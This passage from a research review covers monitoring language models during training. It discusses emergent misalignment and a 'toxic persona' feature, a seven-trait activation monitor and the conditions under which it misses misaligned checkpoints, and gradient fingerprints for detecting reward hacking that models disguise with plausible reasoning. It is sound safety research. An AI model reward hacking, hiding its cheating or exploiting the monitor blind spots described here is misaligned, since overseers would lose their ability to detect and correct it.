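The main test case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They finetuned models on about 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one Qwen coding model, and that it didn't appear when the code was secure or when the dataset presented the flawed code as educational. The rate of misaligned answers depends a lot on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48.

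Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same thing with bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. One version of GPT-4o, finetuned on incorrect car maintenance advice, suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. They also found it in reinforcement learning, when they rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers.

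To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and looked for those that had become more active after finetuning. They steered the model with the 1,000 most promising features and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the finetuned models suppressed them.

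Their explanation is that a model learns many characters during pretraining. Strengthening a malicious one lowers the finetuning loss by making bad code or bad advice more probable, but it also brings out the character's other views, such as its opinions about dictators. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes persona vectors as possible "gateway features", since a small shift along one can bring out many behaviours the model has already learned. It also cites evidence that adjusting a persona gives gradient descent a steeper path to low loss than learning the narrow behaviour alone. This resembles the earlier result that weights learn faster when many tasks share them.

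If developers had unknowingly finetuned a model on flawed code, the persona's growth would far exceed any use it has for writing good code. None of these experiments tested whether the persona's current strength contributes to its further growth.

Nadaf's experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model make it less likely that such directions are just a by-product. He found a small set of directions that already separated a reckless speaker from a cautious one before any finetuning on bad data. Removing them from the activations throughout finetuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the finetuning data, so it was not very selective.

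### A monitor built from seven traits

Nghiem and colleagues turned the idea into an alarm that runs during finetuning. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) and seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They finetuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, and saved a checkpoint every ten steps.

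At each checkpoint the model also answered 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The researchers called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6 per cent of the usable answers were misaligned. For each model, they fitted a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to predict the percentage of misaligned answers from the seven drift values. They calibrated it on four finetuning datasets and tested it on three others: risky financial advice; subtle misinformation about medicine, law and security; and number sequences with sinister associations.

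The test covered 468 checkpoints from 36 runs, 217 of them dangerous. The monitor missed four of the dangerous ones (1.8 per cent) and flagged five of the safe ones (2.0 per cent). Its AUROC was 0.989, meaning that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint would get a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one about 99 times in 100. Other signals did considerably worse:

| What the monitor measured | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
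|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along one "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Drift along its most common direction only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits mattered. The monitor missed 36.9 per cent of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for qualities such as humour and formality, and 43.9 per cent when it used seven random directions.

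The headline figures still overstate performance somewhat. They come from the best of three fitting methods, and another that missed nearly as few checkpoints flagged 11.6 per cent of the safe ones. Checkpoints from the same run are also far from independent. All 12 runs that stayed safe used the number sequences, which barely changed the models, so their checkpoints, 156 of the 251 safe ones, were easy to leave unflagged. The five false alarms all came from the other 95, in runs that later became dangerous, so one could reasonably count them as early warnings.

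The monitor also depends heavily on having similar failures in its calibration data. When Nghiem and colleagues left bad medical advice out of the calibration data and tested on it, the monitor missed 85 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. In another test, they withheld all the harmful-advice datasets. The monitor missed 68 per cent of dangerous checkpoints when they calibrated it on the remaining datasets alone, but only 7.6 per cent when they added stories endorsing reckless sports. The calibration data apparently don't have to cover the same subject, but they must include models that became clearly misaligned.

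### Mostly an alarm for the present

In 24 of the 36 runs, both the measured misalignment and the monitor's prediction crossed the 6 per cent threshold. The prediction crossed first in four of these, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. The mean lead time was 0.4 training steps and the median was zero. Checkpoints were ten steps apart, so the monitor gave effectively no warning. The lead time was longer for Llama on the financial advice, with a mean of ten steps, or one checkpoint.

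A difference of one checkpoint may not mean much in either direction. If a model's true rate of misaligned answers is 6 per cent, chance alone will typically move the rate measured from only 72 answers by nearly three percentage points. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using the monitor as a screening tool to decide when to run a full behavioural test, which is sensible because reading activations doesn't require the model to write any answers.

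A result from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looks more like early warning. They finetuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. When 5 per cent of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code. But these were separate models trained on different mixtures, so the gap shows that the feature is sensitive without showing that it gives developers time to act. The researchers had also chosen the feature because it tracked misalignment they already knew about.

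### Harmless drift and changed settings

Harmless finetuning can also cause substantial drift. Nghiem and colleagues paired each of the reckless sports stories with a safety-conscious story written for the same prompt, and finetuned separate copies of each model on the two sets. The safety-conscious stories caused 72 per cent as much drift as the reckless ones in Llama and 65 per cent as much in Qwen. But fewer than 0.5 per cent of answers were misaligned after finetuning on the safety-conscious stories, compared with between 7.4 and 26.4 per cent after finetuning on the reckless ones.

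The full set of seven values separated the two versions fairly well, missing 6.2 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and flagging 0.9 per cent of safe ones. The monitor did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints. An alarm that used only distance along the main direction of drift was much less useful, flagging about 69 per cent of checkpoints in harmless runs lasting 626 steps. The researchers largely fixed this by adding the step number and the average rate of drift, so that the alarm could allow for slow accumulation.

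Full finetuning, which updates all of a model's weights, moves the model much faster than LoRA does. The size of the drift levelled off by step 10 instead of building up over about 60 steps, so nearly all of it happened before the first checkpoint after the start. The monitor calibrated on LoRA still ranked checkpoints well, but its threshold was wrong and it missed about 22 per cent of the dangerous ones.

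Transfer to larger models was unpredictable. In tests on two 14-billion-parameter models, a monitor calibrated on the four smaller models caught every dangerous checkpoint in Phi-4 but none in Qwen. Recalibrating on that Qwen model reduced the miss rate to 16.4 per cent. Even rewording the prompts used to extract the directions raised the miss rate on the original test from 1.8 to 8.8 per cent, although the ranking of checkpoints hardly changed.

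When finetuning started from a model that was already misaligned, the monitor never raised an alarm, and recalibration didn't reliably fix this. This is the most troubling failure for anyone looking for a growing component. The monitor measures change since the starting checkpoint, so if a harmful disposition grew during pretraining and developers began monitoring only at finetuning, its earlier growth would be part of the baseline.

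### Gradient fingerprints for reward hacking

Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task, requires a different kind of signal because the same model may solve some problems honestly and cheat on others. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies individual responses. In one of its settings, the prompt for a maths problem includes the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. The model learns to use this answer while writing plausible-looking reasoning, so reading the reasoning may not expose the cheating.

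Their method asks how the model's parameters would have to change to make a given response more probable:

1. Choose the five layers in which the activations change most from one layer to the next, and attach small LoRA matrices to them.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the response with respect to those matrices. Compress it with a random projection and scale it to length one, so that only its direction counts. This is the response's fingerprint.
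3. Sort the fingerprints from many responses into two clusters, and inspect the 16 responses nearest each centre to decide which cluster is the hacking one. (In the experiments, a strong language model stood in for the human expert.)
4. Score every other response by its relative distance from the two centres.

For maths and code, the researchers could check whether the model had relied on a correct hint by replacing it with a wrong one. If the model had solved the problem with the correct hint but then got it wrong, it had relied on the hint. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is high only if a method catches most hacked responses and most of the responses it flags are hacked. On code, the fingerprints scored around 80 per cent. A language model reading the reasoning scored about 10 per cent, and a method that cuts the reasoning short to see whether the model can already answer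 scored about 60 per cent.

On maths, fingerprints detected hacking from the earliest checkpoints tested, before it became dominant at around step 20. The other two methods reached at most 43 and 53 per cent in that period. The fingerprints' performance fell once more than 90 per cent of responses were hacked, because the clustering tends to make groups of similar size. The method also always produces two clusters, even if no response is hacked, so somebody has to recognise when neither should be labelled as hacking.

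A fingerprint is more closely tied to learning than a trait direction, because it describes the update that would reinforce a response. Nadaf used gradients in a related way to forecast emergent misalignment. He measured how much the first finetuning step would favour misaligned over aligned answers to each question, and found a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes over up to 375 steps. Most of this correlation seems to reflect that some answers are easier to shift than others, whatever the training data. After training on insecure code, his models gave no more misaligned answers in free conversation than after training on the educational version.

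### What trait monitoring gives up

Trait monitoring can detect only the dispositions that someone has chosen to measure, and it may not be possible to extract a usable direction for each one. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard extraction procedure fails for some traits, although a direction from a related finetuned model can sometimes be used instead. Sparse autoencoders reduce the need to choose traits in advance. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the toxic persona feature among the 100 features whose activation had risen most on the finetuning data. They did not need their misalignment test to find these 100 features, but they did need it to show which ones mattered.

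A direction's name can also overstate what the direction measures. Power-seeking contributed least on average to the monitor's predictions, although it sounds like the most relevant of the seven traits for detecting a component that gains influence. One of the prompts that defined its opposite told the model to be fully corrigible, so the direction mixes at least two ideas. Rewording the prompts could also change it considerably. A monitor using honesty alone missed only 2.8 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues advise treating the seven directions as a joint coordinate system rather than as separate measurements of seven traits. They also leave hidden backdoors and models that recognise tests to future work. A disposition that appears only on a rare trigger might not affect the average over 115 neutral prompts.

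Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the component responsible. The residual stream is a sum, so its movement along a trait direction is also a sum:

total drift along d = sum over components of (change in that component's output · d)

A total drift of −1.0 could come from one head, from 100 heads contributing −0.01 each, or from one head contributing −3.0 while others contribute +2.0. In the last case, the total would badly understate that head's growth. Researchers could in principle calculate each contribution at every checkpoint, which would connect trait monitoring to the study of components. Nghiem and colleagues monitored only the totals, and they say their method detects the onset of misalignment without identifying its cause.

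Steady pressure from the training data could also make a component's contribution rise, so the rise alone wouldn't show that the component was reinforcing itself. To distinguish these causes, researchers would have to change the component's strength at one checkpoint, continue training on the same data, and see whether its later growth changed.

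## Whether the same component can be followed through training

An experiment like that, like any growth curve, assumes that researchers are measuring the same component at each checkpoint. An attention head has a fixed position in the architecture. The third head in layer 5, for example, keeps that position throughout training, but training can change what it does. A feature has no fixed position. Researchers identify a flattery feature by its meaning, and the network may represent flattery along a different direction at the next checkpoint.

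### Features that rotate

Barez and colleagues describe following a component through training as a correspondence problem. Two checkpoints may represent much the same concepts with different sets of directions (different bases), so a feature from one has no automatic counterpart in the other. A probe (a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations) or a sparse autoencoder trained on one checkpoint works less well on another.

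A two-dimensional example shows how a feature's rotation distorts its growth curve. Suppose that at step 10,000 a flattery feature points along (1, 0), and a certain text activates it with strength 5, giving an activation of (5, 0). By step 50,000 the feature has rotated to (0.6, 0.8). The same text still activates it with strength 5, but the activation is now (3, 4). Measured along the old direction, flattery seems to have fallen from 5 to 3. After a quarter turn it would seem to have vanished, and an unrelated feature that rotated towards (1, 0) would look like growing flattery. Trait monitors with fixed directions therefore depend on features not rotating much.

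Training a new autoencoder at every checkpoint can't reliably show whether a feature has persisted. Each autoencoder numbers its features differently, and autoencoders with different random initializations learn partly different features, so a feature missing from a later autoencoder may still be present in the model. Barez and colleagues describe SAE-Track, a method that initializes each checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous one, which keeps the numbering aligned. Studies using SAE-Track suggest that a feature's direction keeps drifting for a while after its meaning has settled.

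### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning a single list of features for several checkpoints at once. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to compare two or three checkpoints from the same run:

1. They run the same text through each checkpoint c and record the activations x_c at one layer.
2. An encoder combines all of these into one list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(Σ W_c x_c + b), where each checkpoint has its own encoding matrix W_c.
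3. A separate decoder for each checkpoint rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the shared list: x_c ≈ D_c f + b_c.

Training the crosscoder reduces the rebuilding error at all checkpoints together, with a penalty that keeps most feature strengths at zero. Feature 4,897 is the same entry at every checkpoint, although each decoder has its own direction and length for it. In the flattery example, a crosscoder could assign both (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) to one feature and correctly show that its length hadn't changed. A length near zero at a checkpoint would mean the feature was absent there.

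A feature can be present without affecting the task. Bayazit and colleagues therefore also estimated what happens when a feature is absent from the computation. Their tests were mostly about subject–verb agreement, and they measured the error as log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb). The indirect effect of a feature is the rise in this number when its strength goes to zero. The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total:

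share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / sum of |effects| at all the checkpoints

A feature's share at a checkpoint is the increase in error from removing it there, divided by the sum of the increases at all three checkpoints. In Pythia's one-billion-parameter model, after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, a feature for the singular noun "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99.

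The researchers followed features through training in three models of about a billion parameters, with 16,384 features from the middle layer of each. Features that appeared early in training tended to respond to particular word fragments, and later ones to grammatical classes. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, some features that had served a single language were replaced by features that several languages shared. Pythia's accuracy on agreement had passed 90 per cent by 4 billion tokens and then barely changed, but the features it depended on kept changing until the end of training.

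The shares are poorly suited to monitoring growth because they omit the size and sign of the effects. Effects of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.008 give the same shares as the example above, though the feature hardly matters at any point. A feature that first helps the task and later harms it by the same amount looks perfectly stable. The unscaled effects would be more useful, but Bayazit and colleagues estimated them from gradients, which doesn't guarantee that they match the result of removing the feature.

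Crosscoders can also show a new feature where there is none. According to Barez and colleagues, the usual sparsity penalty can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both have it. Better variants reduce this error, but current methods still can't reliably distinguish a new feature from an old one whose direction has rotated. Barez and colleagues recommend treating any apparently new feature as a hypothesis. That seems right, so a crosscoder result alone is weak evidence that a component has appeared or grown.

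### A readout that is still learning

Even a component that stays exactly the same can appear to grow if the network changes around it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, point to the readout, the final matrix that turns the last vector into a score for every possible token. The score for a token is h · w, where h is the vector and w is the token's row in the matrix. Between two checkpoints it changes by

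Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

Only the first term comes from the vector alone. At step 1,000, Pythia's one-billion-parameter model wrongly ranks "is" above "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues applied the readout from the end of training to the same vector, "are" ranked higher.

Suppose a head always adds (1, 1) to the final vector, and a token's row in the readout changes from (0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3). The head's direct contribution to that token's score rises from 0.3 to 0.8. Its influence on the output has grown, but only because the readout changed. Researchers can check for this by scoring both checkpoints through the same readout.

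The check matters most early in training. In Pythia, the readout reorganised mainly between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training, around the time induction heads form. He and colleagues also trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. With a faster readout, the models' answers reflected the information in their vectors sooner, but the final loss hardly changed.

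They followed the readout itself by fitting a crosscoder to its weights instead of to activations. The crosscoder covered 32 checkpoints at once, in models of up to about 7 billion parameters, and explained 81 to 92 per cent of the variation. The method needs only the saved weights, not text, but it tracks just one part of the network.

### Induction heads that stop being induction heads

The matching problem doesn't arise for heads, so the question is whether each head keeps the same function through training. Xu tested this in two dense models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, which use all their parameters for every token. Xu also tested OLMoE, a mixture of experts that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token. The paper reports ten checkpoints per model but lists nine for each dense model and eight for OLMoE.

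The main measurement is a selectivity screen. Xu generated 2,000 sequences of random tokens, each containing a pair A B and ending with a second A, and recorded where every head attended from that last position. Selectivity is the attention on the correct token, B, divided by the average attention on other positions. A head that puts 20 per cent of its attention on B and spreads the rest evenly over 250 other positions scores 62.5. Heads that scored at least 50 counted as members of the induction circuit. Xu screened all the heads again at every checkpoint, so the screen could detect early members that later dropped out.

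A second measurement, the participation ratio, estimates how many independent directions a head's output uses across the sequences:

PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the fraction of the output's total squared size that lies along direction i. An output spread equally over four directions has a ratio of 4, and one split 90 to 10 between two directions has a ratio of about 1.4. For Pythia's strongest induction head, the ratio jumped from 2.6 to 27 by 0.54 billion tokens. Its selectivity was still below 4 at 1.07 billion tokens, and had reached 172 by 6.3 billion. In all ten of the final induction heads that Xu sampled, the ratio rose before selectivity crossed the threshold or at the same checkpoint. But it also rises in heads that are becoming attention sinks, so it indicates that a head is specialising without identifying the specialty.

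The screen found about two-thirds of the final induction circuit within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of training. This seems to contradict its other result, that the circuit at formation and the final circuit had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. Jaccard similarity is the number of members two sets share, divided by the number of distinct members in the two sets combined.

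Suppose heads P, Q, R, S and T pass the screen early, and P, Q and U pass it at the end. Two of the three final heads were on the early list, which gives the two-thirds figure. But only two of the six heads across both lists appear on both, so the Jaccard similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. Xu's counts for Pythia fit this example, since the early list contains most of the final circuit along with several heads that later drop out. OLMo has the same score for a different reason, because its circuit gained heads and lost none. For example, a circuit that grows from one head to three without losing any also scores 0.33.

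With circuits this small, a single head near the threshold can change the overlap a lot. When Xu tried thresholds between 30 and 100, the overlap ranged from 0.2 to 0.5. But some heads changed far too much for the choice of threshold to explain. The two most selective heads in OLMoE's first checkpoint scored 165 and 156, and by the end of training had fallen to 3 and 1.

### What became of the heads that dropped out

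A head can lose the attention pattern of an induction head and still contribute to induction. To find out whether this had happened, Xu removed heads and measured the change in accuracy on the random sequences:

| Heads removed | Role by the end of training | Change at formation (percentage points) | Change at the end (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three early induction heads in Pythia | Attention sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
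| One early induction head in OLMoE | Attention sink | Not reported | −0.3 |
| One early induction head in OLMoE | Duplicate-token head | Not reported | −3.1 |
| One OLMoE head that was never an induction head | Duplicate-token head | Not reported | −3.2 |

The heads that had become sinks no longer mattered for induction. A duplicate-token head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token, and finding that occurrence is part of how the induction circuit works. The OLMoE head that took on this role had therefore changed roles within the circuit. Its selectivity fell from 156 to 1, and anyone plotting that score would have concluded that the head had lost its function.

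The numbers in the last column are small partly because the models solved only about 4 to 5 per cent of these sequences at the end of training, so a drop of three points is most of their accuracy. At that level, a single comparison with random heads can vary by several points, so Xu compared each result with between four and eight sets of random heads from the same layers. The results for both duplicate-token heads clearly differed from those for the random heads. However, induction heads turned into duplicate-token heads in only one of the three models, and nobody knows whether that is typical.

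### The spread of attention sinks

Sinks behaved differently, since no head that became a sink ever stopped being one. OLMo had no sinks up to 52 billion tokens. At 117 billion tokens, 19 of its 256 heads (7 per cent) were sinks, and at the next checkpoint, 264 billion, 180 were (70 per cent). The share later levelled off at 81 per cent. It climbed gradually in the other two models, to 58 per cent in Pythia and 76 per cent in OLMoE. OLMoE had the same kind of training data as OLMo, so the data alone can't explain OLMo's jump.

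None of the three models had sinks in its first two layers at any checkpoint. Sinks first appeared around the middle of the network and spread outwards. Xu suggests that a sink may let a head do nothing, which becomes useful only once earlier layers have mixed information between positions. Sinks grew substantially with no sign of danger, although the study didn't look for harmful behaviour.

All of these results come from a single-author preprint with one training run per model. The sparse checkpoints make the jump in OLMo especially hard to interpret, because the checkpoints on either side of it are 147 billion tokens apart and the sinks could have spread steadily in between. Another run might also produce turnover in different heads, so the study is evidence that heads change function, but not of which heads will.

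### Algorithms that outlast their heads

The turnover would matter less if the computation stayed the same. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found evidence of this in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". At the end of training, the models did this in three steps:

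1. Induction heads and, in most of the models, duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. A second group of heads passes this on, so that later heads attend to "John" less.
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

Different heads filled these roles at different points in training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began acting as a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. On a different task, one head stopped continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" just as another started.

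To test whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads in each role again at many checkpoints. They then disrupted the connection from one role to the next and divided the effect by the effect of disrupting everything that could feed into the next step. If disrupting one group's connection lowers the score by 3 and disrupting all of them lowers it by 4, that group accounts for 75 per cent of the step. Once the circuit had formed, these percentages stayed fairly steady, generally above 50, and above 70 for the heads that produce the answer.

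This is decent evidence that an algorithm can persist while its parts are replaced, but it covers one simple task in one family of models. The researchers expect that results might differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions. Singh and colleagues' small transformer is already a counterexample of sorts, because its accuracy held up while it switched from using labels in the context to using memorized ones.

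Larger models in the study had steadier circuits, with fewer sharp changes in which components belonged to them. This is mildly encouraging for tracking heads in bigger models, although some of their circuits still changed substantially late in training.

### A head that takes on a harder job

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found heads that moved from one mechanism to another. A function-vector head's output encodes the task a prompt is demonstrating. If a prompt lists words with their opposites, the output represents something like "give the opposite". The researchers averaged a head's output over many prompts for one task and inserted that average into prompts whose example answers they had shuffled. They scored the head by how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

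The researchers followed the heads through eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started with induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then declined while their function-vector scores rose, and the researchers found no heads that showed the reverse pattern.

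One explanation is that induction helps a head learn a more effective mechanism, which then replaces it. The other is that these heads end up doing both, and their induction scores fall because they now divide their attention. Yin and Steinhardt lean towards the first, because removing function-vector heads that had low induction scores still did a lot of damage to learning from examples. But the first explanation doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. A much better test, which Yin and Steinhardt leave to future work, would be to remove induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

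Either way, an induction score would have been misleading, because it fell in these heads as they took on a role that turned out to matter more. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing function-vector heads badly hurt learning from examples, while removing induction heads with low function-vector scores hurt it about as little as removing random heads. But induction heads had more effect on Olsson and colleagues' loss-based measure, so the same head can seem important or unimportant depending on which kind of in-context learning researchers measure.

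### Which unit to track

For excess growth, the most useful unit is probably the function, meaning a job such as copying names or agreeing with the user. Developers care whether an assistant increasingly agrees with mistaken users, whichever heads are responsible. Suppose that agreement has an influence of 0.20 at two checkpoints, but head P's part in it falls from 0.15 to 0.02 while head Q's rises from 0.05 to 0.18. A curve for Q alone would show growth of more than threefold, though the assistant is no more agreeable than before. (Real contributions don't add up this neatly, because heads can back each other up.)

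Self-reinforcement is a claim about particular parts of the network, so testing it requires a component that can be identified throughout training, such as the head at a given layer and index. If a function's influence stays steady while the heads that perform it change, one head's early lead is unlikely to be the cause, and continued pressure from the training data is a better explanation. This argument is weaker in reinforcement learning, where a function can affect the data that strengthens it even if different heads perform it at different times.

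Researchers can track a circuit through training only if they define its members by their roles and search for them again at each checkpoint, as Tigges and colleagues did. A list of heads from the final model leaves out heads that filled those roles only earlier, and a list from early training becomes outdated as other heads take over. When one head does several jobs, tracking features is worth the extra work because the head's total influence can hide growth in just one job.

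In practice this means measuring the function and also recording every head's ablation effect by the head's address, whatever its attention pattern. The ablation record would have revealed the duplicate-token heads that Xu's screen missed. It is also the only one developers can start before they know which function to worry about, though they still need to choose the text on which to measure the effect.

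## Whether internal change comes early enough to give warning

Recording ablation effects at every checkpoint could show developers that a component is growing, but this helps only if they find out in time to act. An alarm that goes off once an assistant is already agreeing with mistaken users has detected the problem without warning of it. Lead time captures the difference:

lead time = step at which the behaviour first appears − step at which the alarm first goes off

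An alarm at step 30,000 for a behaviour that appears at step 40,000 has a lead time of 10,000 steps. If the behaviour appears before the alarm, the lead time is negative, and an ordinary behavioural test would have detected the behaviour sooner.

### Scoring an alarm by when it goes off

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration that a failure can be detected too late to give warning. They studied failures that occur while a finished model is writing, rather than during training, so they measured lead time in tokens. Their test case was the repetition loop, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. They defined the onset as the first token of the first loop.

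Their procedure fixes the alarm threshold before the test. On separate validation data, they chose the lowest threshold at which at most 5 per cent of healthy responses would raise an alarm. They then ran the monitor on new responses and compared each first alarm with the onset. The monitors in the table are linear probes that read one layer's activations:

| Model | Looping responses that raised an alarm | First alarms before the onset | The same share for random alarms | Median first alarm |
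|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 100% | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The Mistral probe caught nearly every loop, but usually too late to prevent it. AUROC, the usual score for such monitors, did not show this difference because it was above 0.99 for all three probes. A rule that flagged only the last token of any response that hit the length limit also scored about 0.999, though it can never give warning. On kinds of prompts that the researchers had kept out of training, the share of first alarms that came before the loop's onset fell to 20 per cent for Llama and 12 per cent for Mistral.

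The same scoring would work for training runs, with checkpoints in place of tokens. By this standard, the seven-trait monitor for emergent misalignment is a detector rather than an early warning, because its median lead time is zero. Developers would have to define the onset of the behaviour carefully, since a more sensitive behavioural test would detect it earlier and shorten every lead time. They would also need the comparison with random alarms, because an alarm that goes off early in every run would come before the behaviour even if the two were unrelated.

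### A circuit that formed before the model knew any facts

A few experiments, including those on grokking and syntactic attention, show that a mechanism can form well before the behaviour it supports. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) gives the best example in a language model. It trained a transformer with 44 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The name always came before the attribute, so the loss on the attribute's tokens showed how much the model knew about that person. The test biographies used sentences that the model had not seen for that person, so memorising the wording didn't help.

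The model first learned how common each attribute value was. Its loss then stayed for a long time at the level expected from predicting with those frequencies alone. With 100 equally common birthplaces of one token each, for example, that level would be ln 100, or about 4.6. The model began to learn who was born where only after this plateau.

To find out what was changing during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues used an experiment they call attention patching:

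1. They trained a reference model and saved checkpoints along the way.
2. They started a new model from scratch, but replaced its attention patterns throughout training with those of one reference checkpoint.
3. They repeated this with different checkpoints and compared how quickly the new models learned.

Attention patterns from later in the plateau generally made learning faster, and patterns from after it removed the plateau. Those from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than untrained ones, probably because the model starts by attending to the words that state the kind of attribute and neglects the name. Attention to the name then rose throughout the plateau. The researchers propose that prediction errors don't reach the parts of the network that could store the fact until attention connects the attribute to the name.

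The patterns that formed during the plateau made a different model learn faster, which is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing. However, a developer who saw the circuit forming could not have worked out from attention alone how soon the model would learn any facts, because the plateau's length depended on the data. It was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data, and it was shorter when some people appeared more often than others.

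Zucchet and colleagues also found that as soon as the models learned facts about individuals, they began to hallucinate, giving overconfident answers about people who were not in the training data. The recall circuit therefore formed before an unwanted behaviour as well as a useful one, but someone watching attention to names would have had no particular reason to expect hallucinations.

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, a single-author paper on mostly small models, proposes a signal that doesn't require knowing the circuit. It fits a set of clusters to the network's hidden vectors, with all the cluster centres starting at the same point. That arrangement becomes unstable once

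β × (largest variance of the hidden vectors in any direction) > 1

where β is the fitted precision of the clusters, meaning one divided by the variance within a cluster. With a largest variance of 4 and a β of 0.5, the product is 2, so the centres should start to separate. In a grokking run, the signal was already past its threshold at step 100, about 8,400 steps before test accuracy moved.

That is an impressive lead, but the delay after the threshold depends heavily on weight decay. Yang finds that the delay scales as weight decay to the power −1.23, so halving the weight decay makes it about 2.3 times as long. Without any weight decay, none of three runs made the transition. Under Yang's theory, such runs can still cross the threshold and never make the transition, which would make the warning a false alarm. The signal therefore seems to be better evidence that a change has become possible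 than that it will happen.

### The problem with looking back

Barez and colleagues accept that cases like the recall circuits show lead time can exist. Their main objection, which also came up with progress measures and the LLC, is that researchers found nearly all the evidence by looking back over finished runs.

Hindsight can make a useless signal look like an early warning. Suppose researchers track 20 signals that have nothing to do with a behaviour, and each is equally likely to change before or after it. About ten will change first, and a paper about any one of them could report a positive lead time. Studying only runs in which the behaviour appeared also leaves out those in which the signal rose and the behaviour didn't follow, so the false-alarm rate remains unknown. And researchers who choose a threshold after seeing the whole curve can always set it low enough to catch the start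 of the rise.

I would expect some of these signals to survive a fair test, since the patching experiment is hard to explain as a coincidence.

 The objection is that nobody knows which ones.

### Searching for transitions nobody expected

Some methods look for transitions without a known circuit. Changepoint detection divides a series of measurements into segments by choosing the breaks that minimise

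total error within the segments + penalty × number of breaks

If a measurement reads 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 at successive checkpoints, treating it as one segment with a mean of 3 gives a total squared error of 24. A break in the middle reduces the error to zero, so the method adds the break if the penalty is below 24.

The method needs measurements from after the break, which shortens the lead time. With a penalty of 15, it would not add a break at the first reading of 5, because the error of a single segment is then only 12. At the second reading of 5, the error rises to 19.2, above the penalty, and the method adds the break. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, waiting for the second reading delays the warning by 1,000 steps.

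In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) trained probes to read linguistic properties from every layer of Pythia's 410-million-parameter model at each checkpoint, and measured how steeply their accuracy rose from one layer to the next. Changepoint detection found a break at step 256, with an average steepness of 39.6 before it and 66.0 after.

Before collecting the data, Rahbar predicted that the steepness would jump when induction heads form, around step 1,000 in Pythia. The jump came much earlier, so the prediction failed. Without the prediction on record, it would have been easy to present the same jump as an early warning of induction heads.

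POLCA, the method Kangaslahti and colleagues used to separate carrying from the other skills in addition, searches for transitions in the loss on individual examples:

1. At each checkpoint, it finds the directions in parameter space along which the loss curves most sharply, and adds the new ones to a list.
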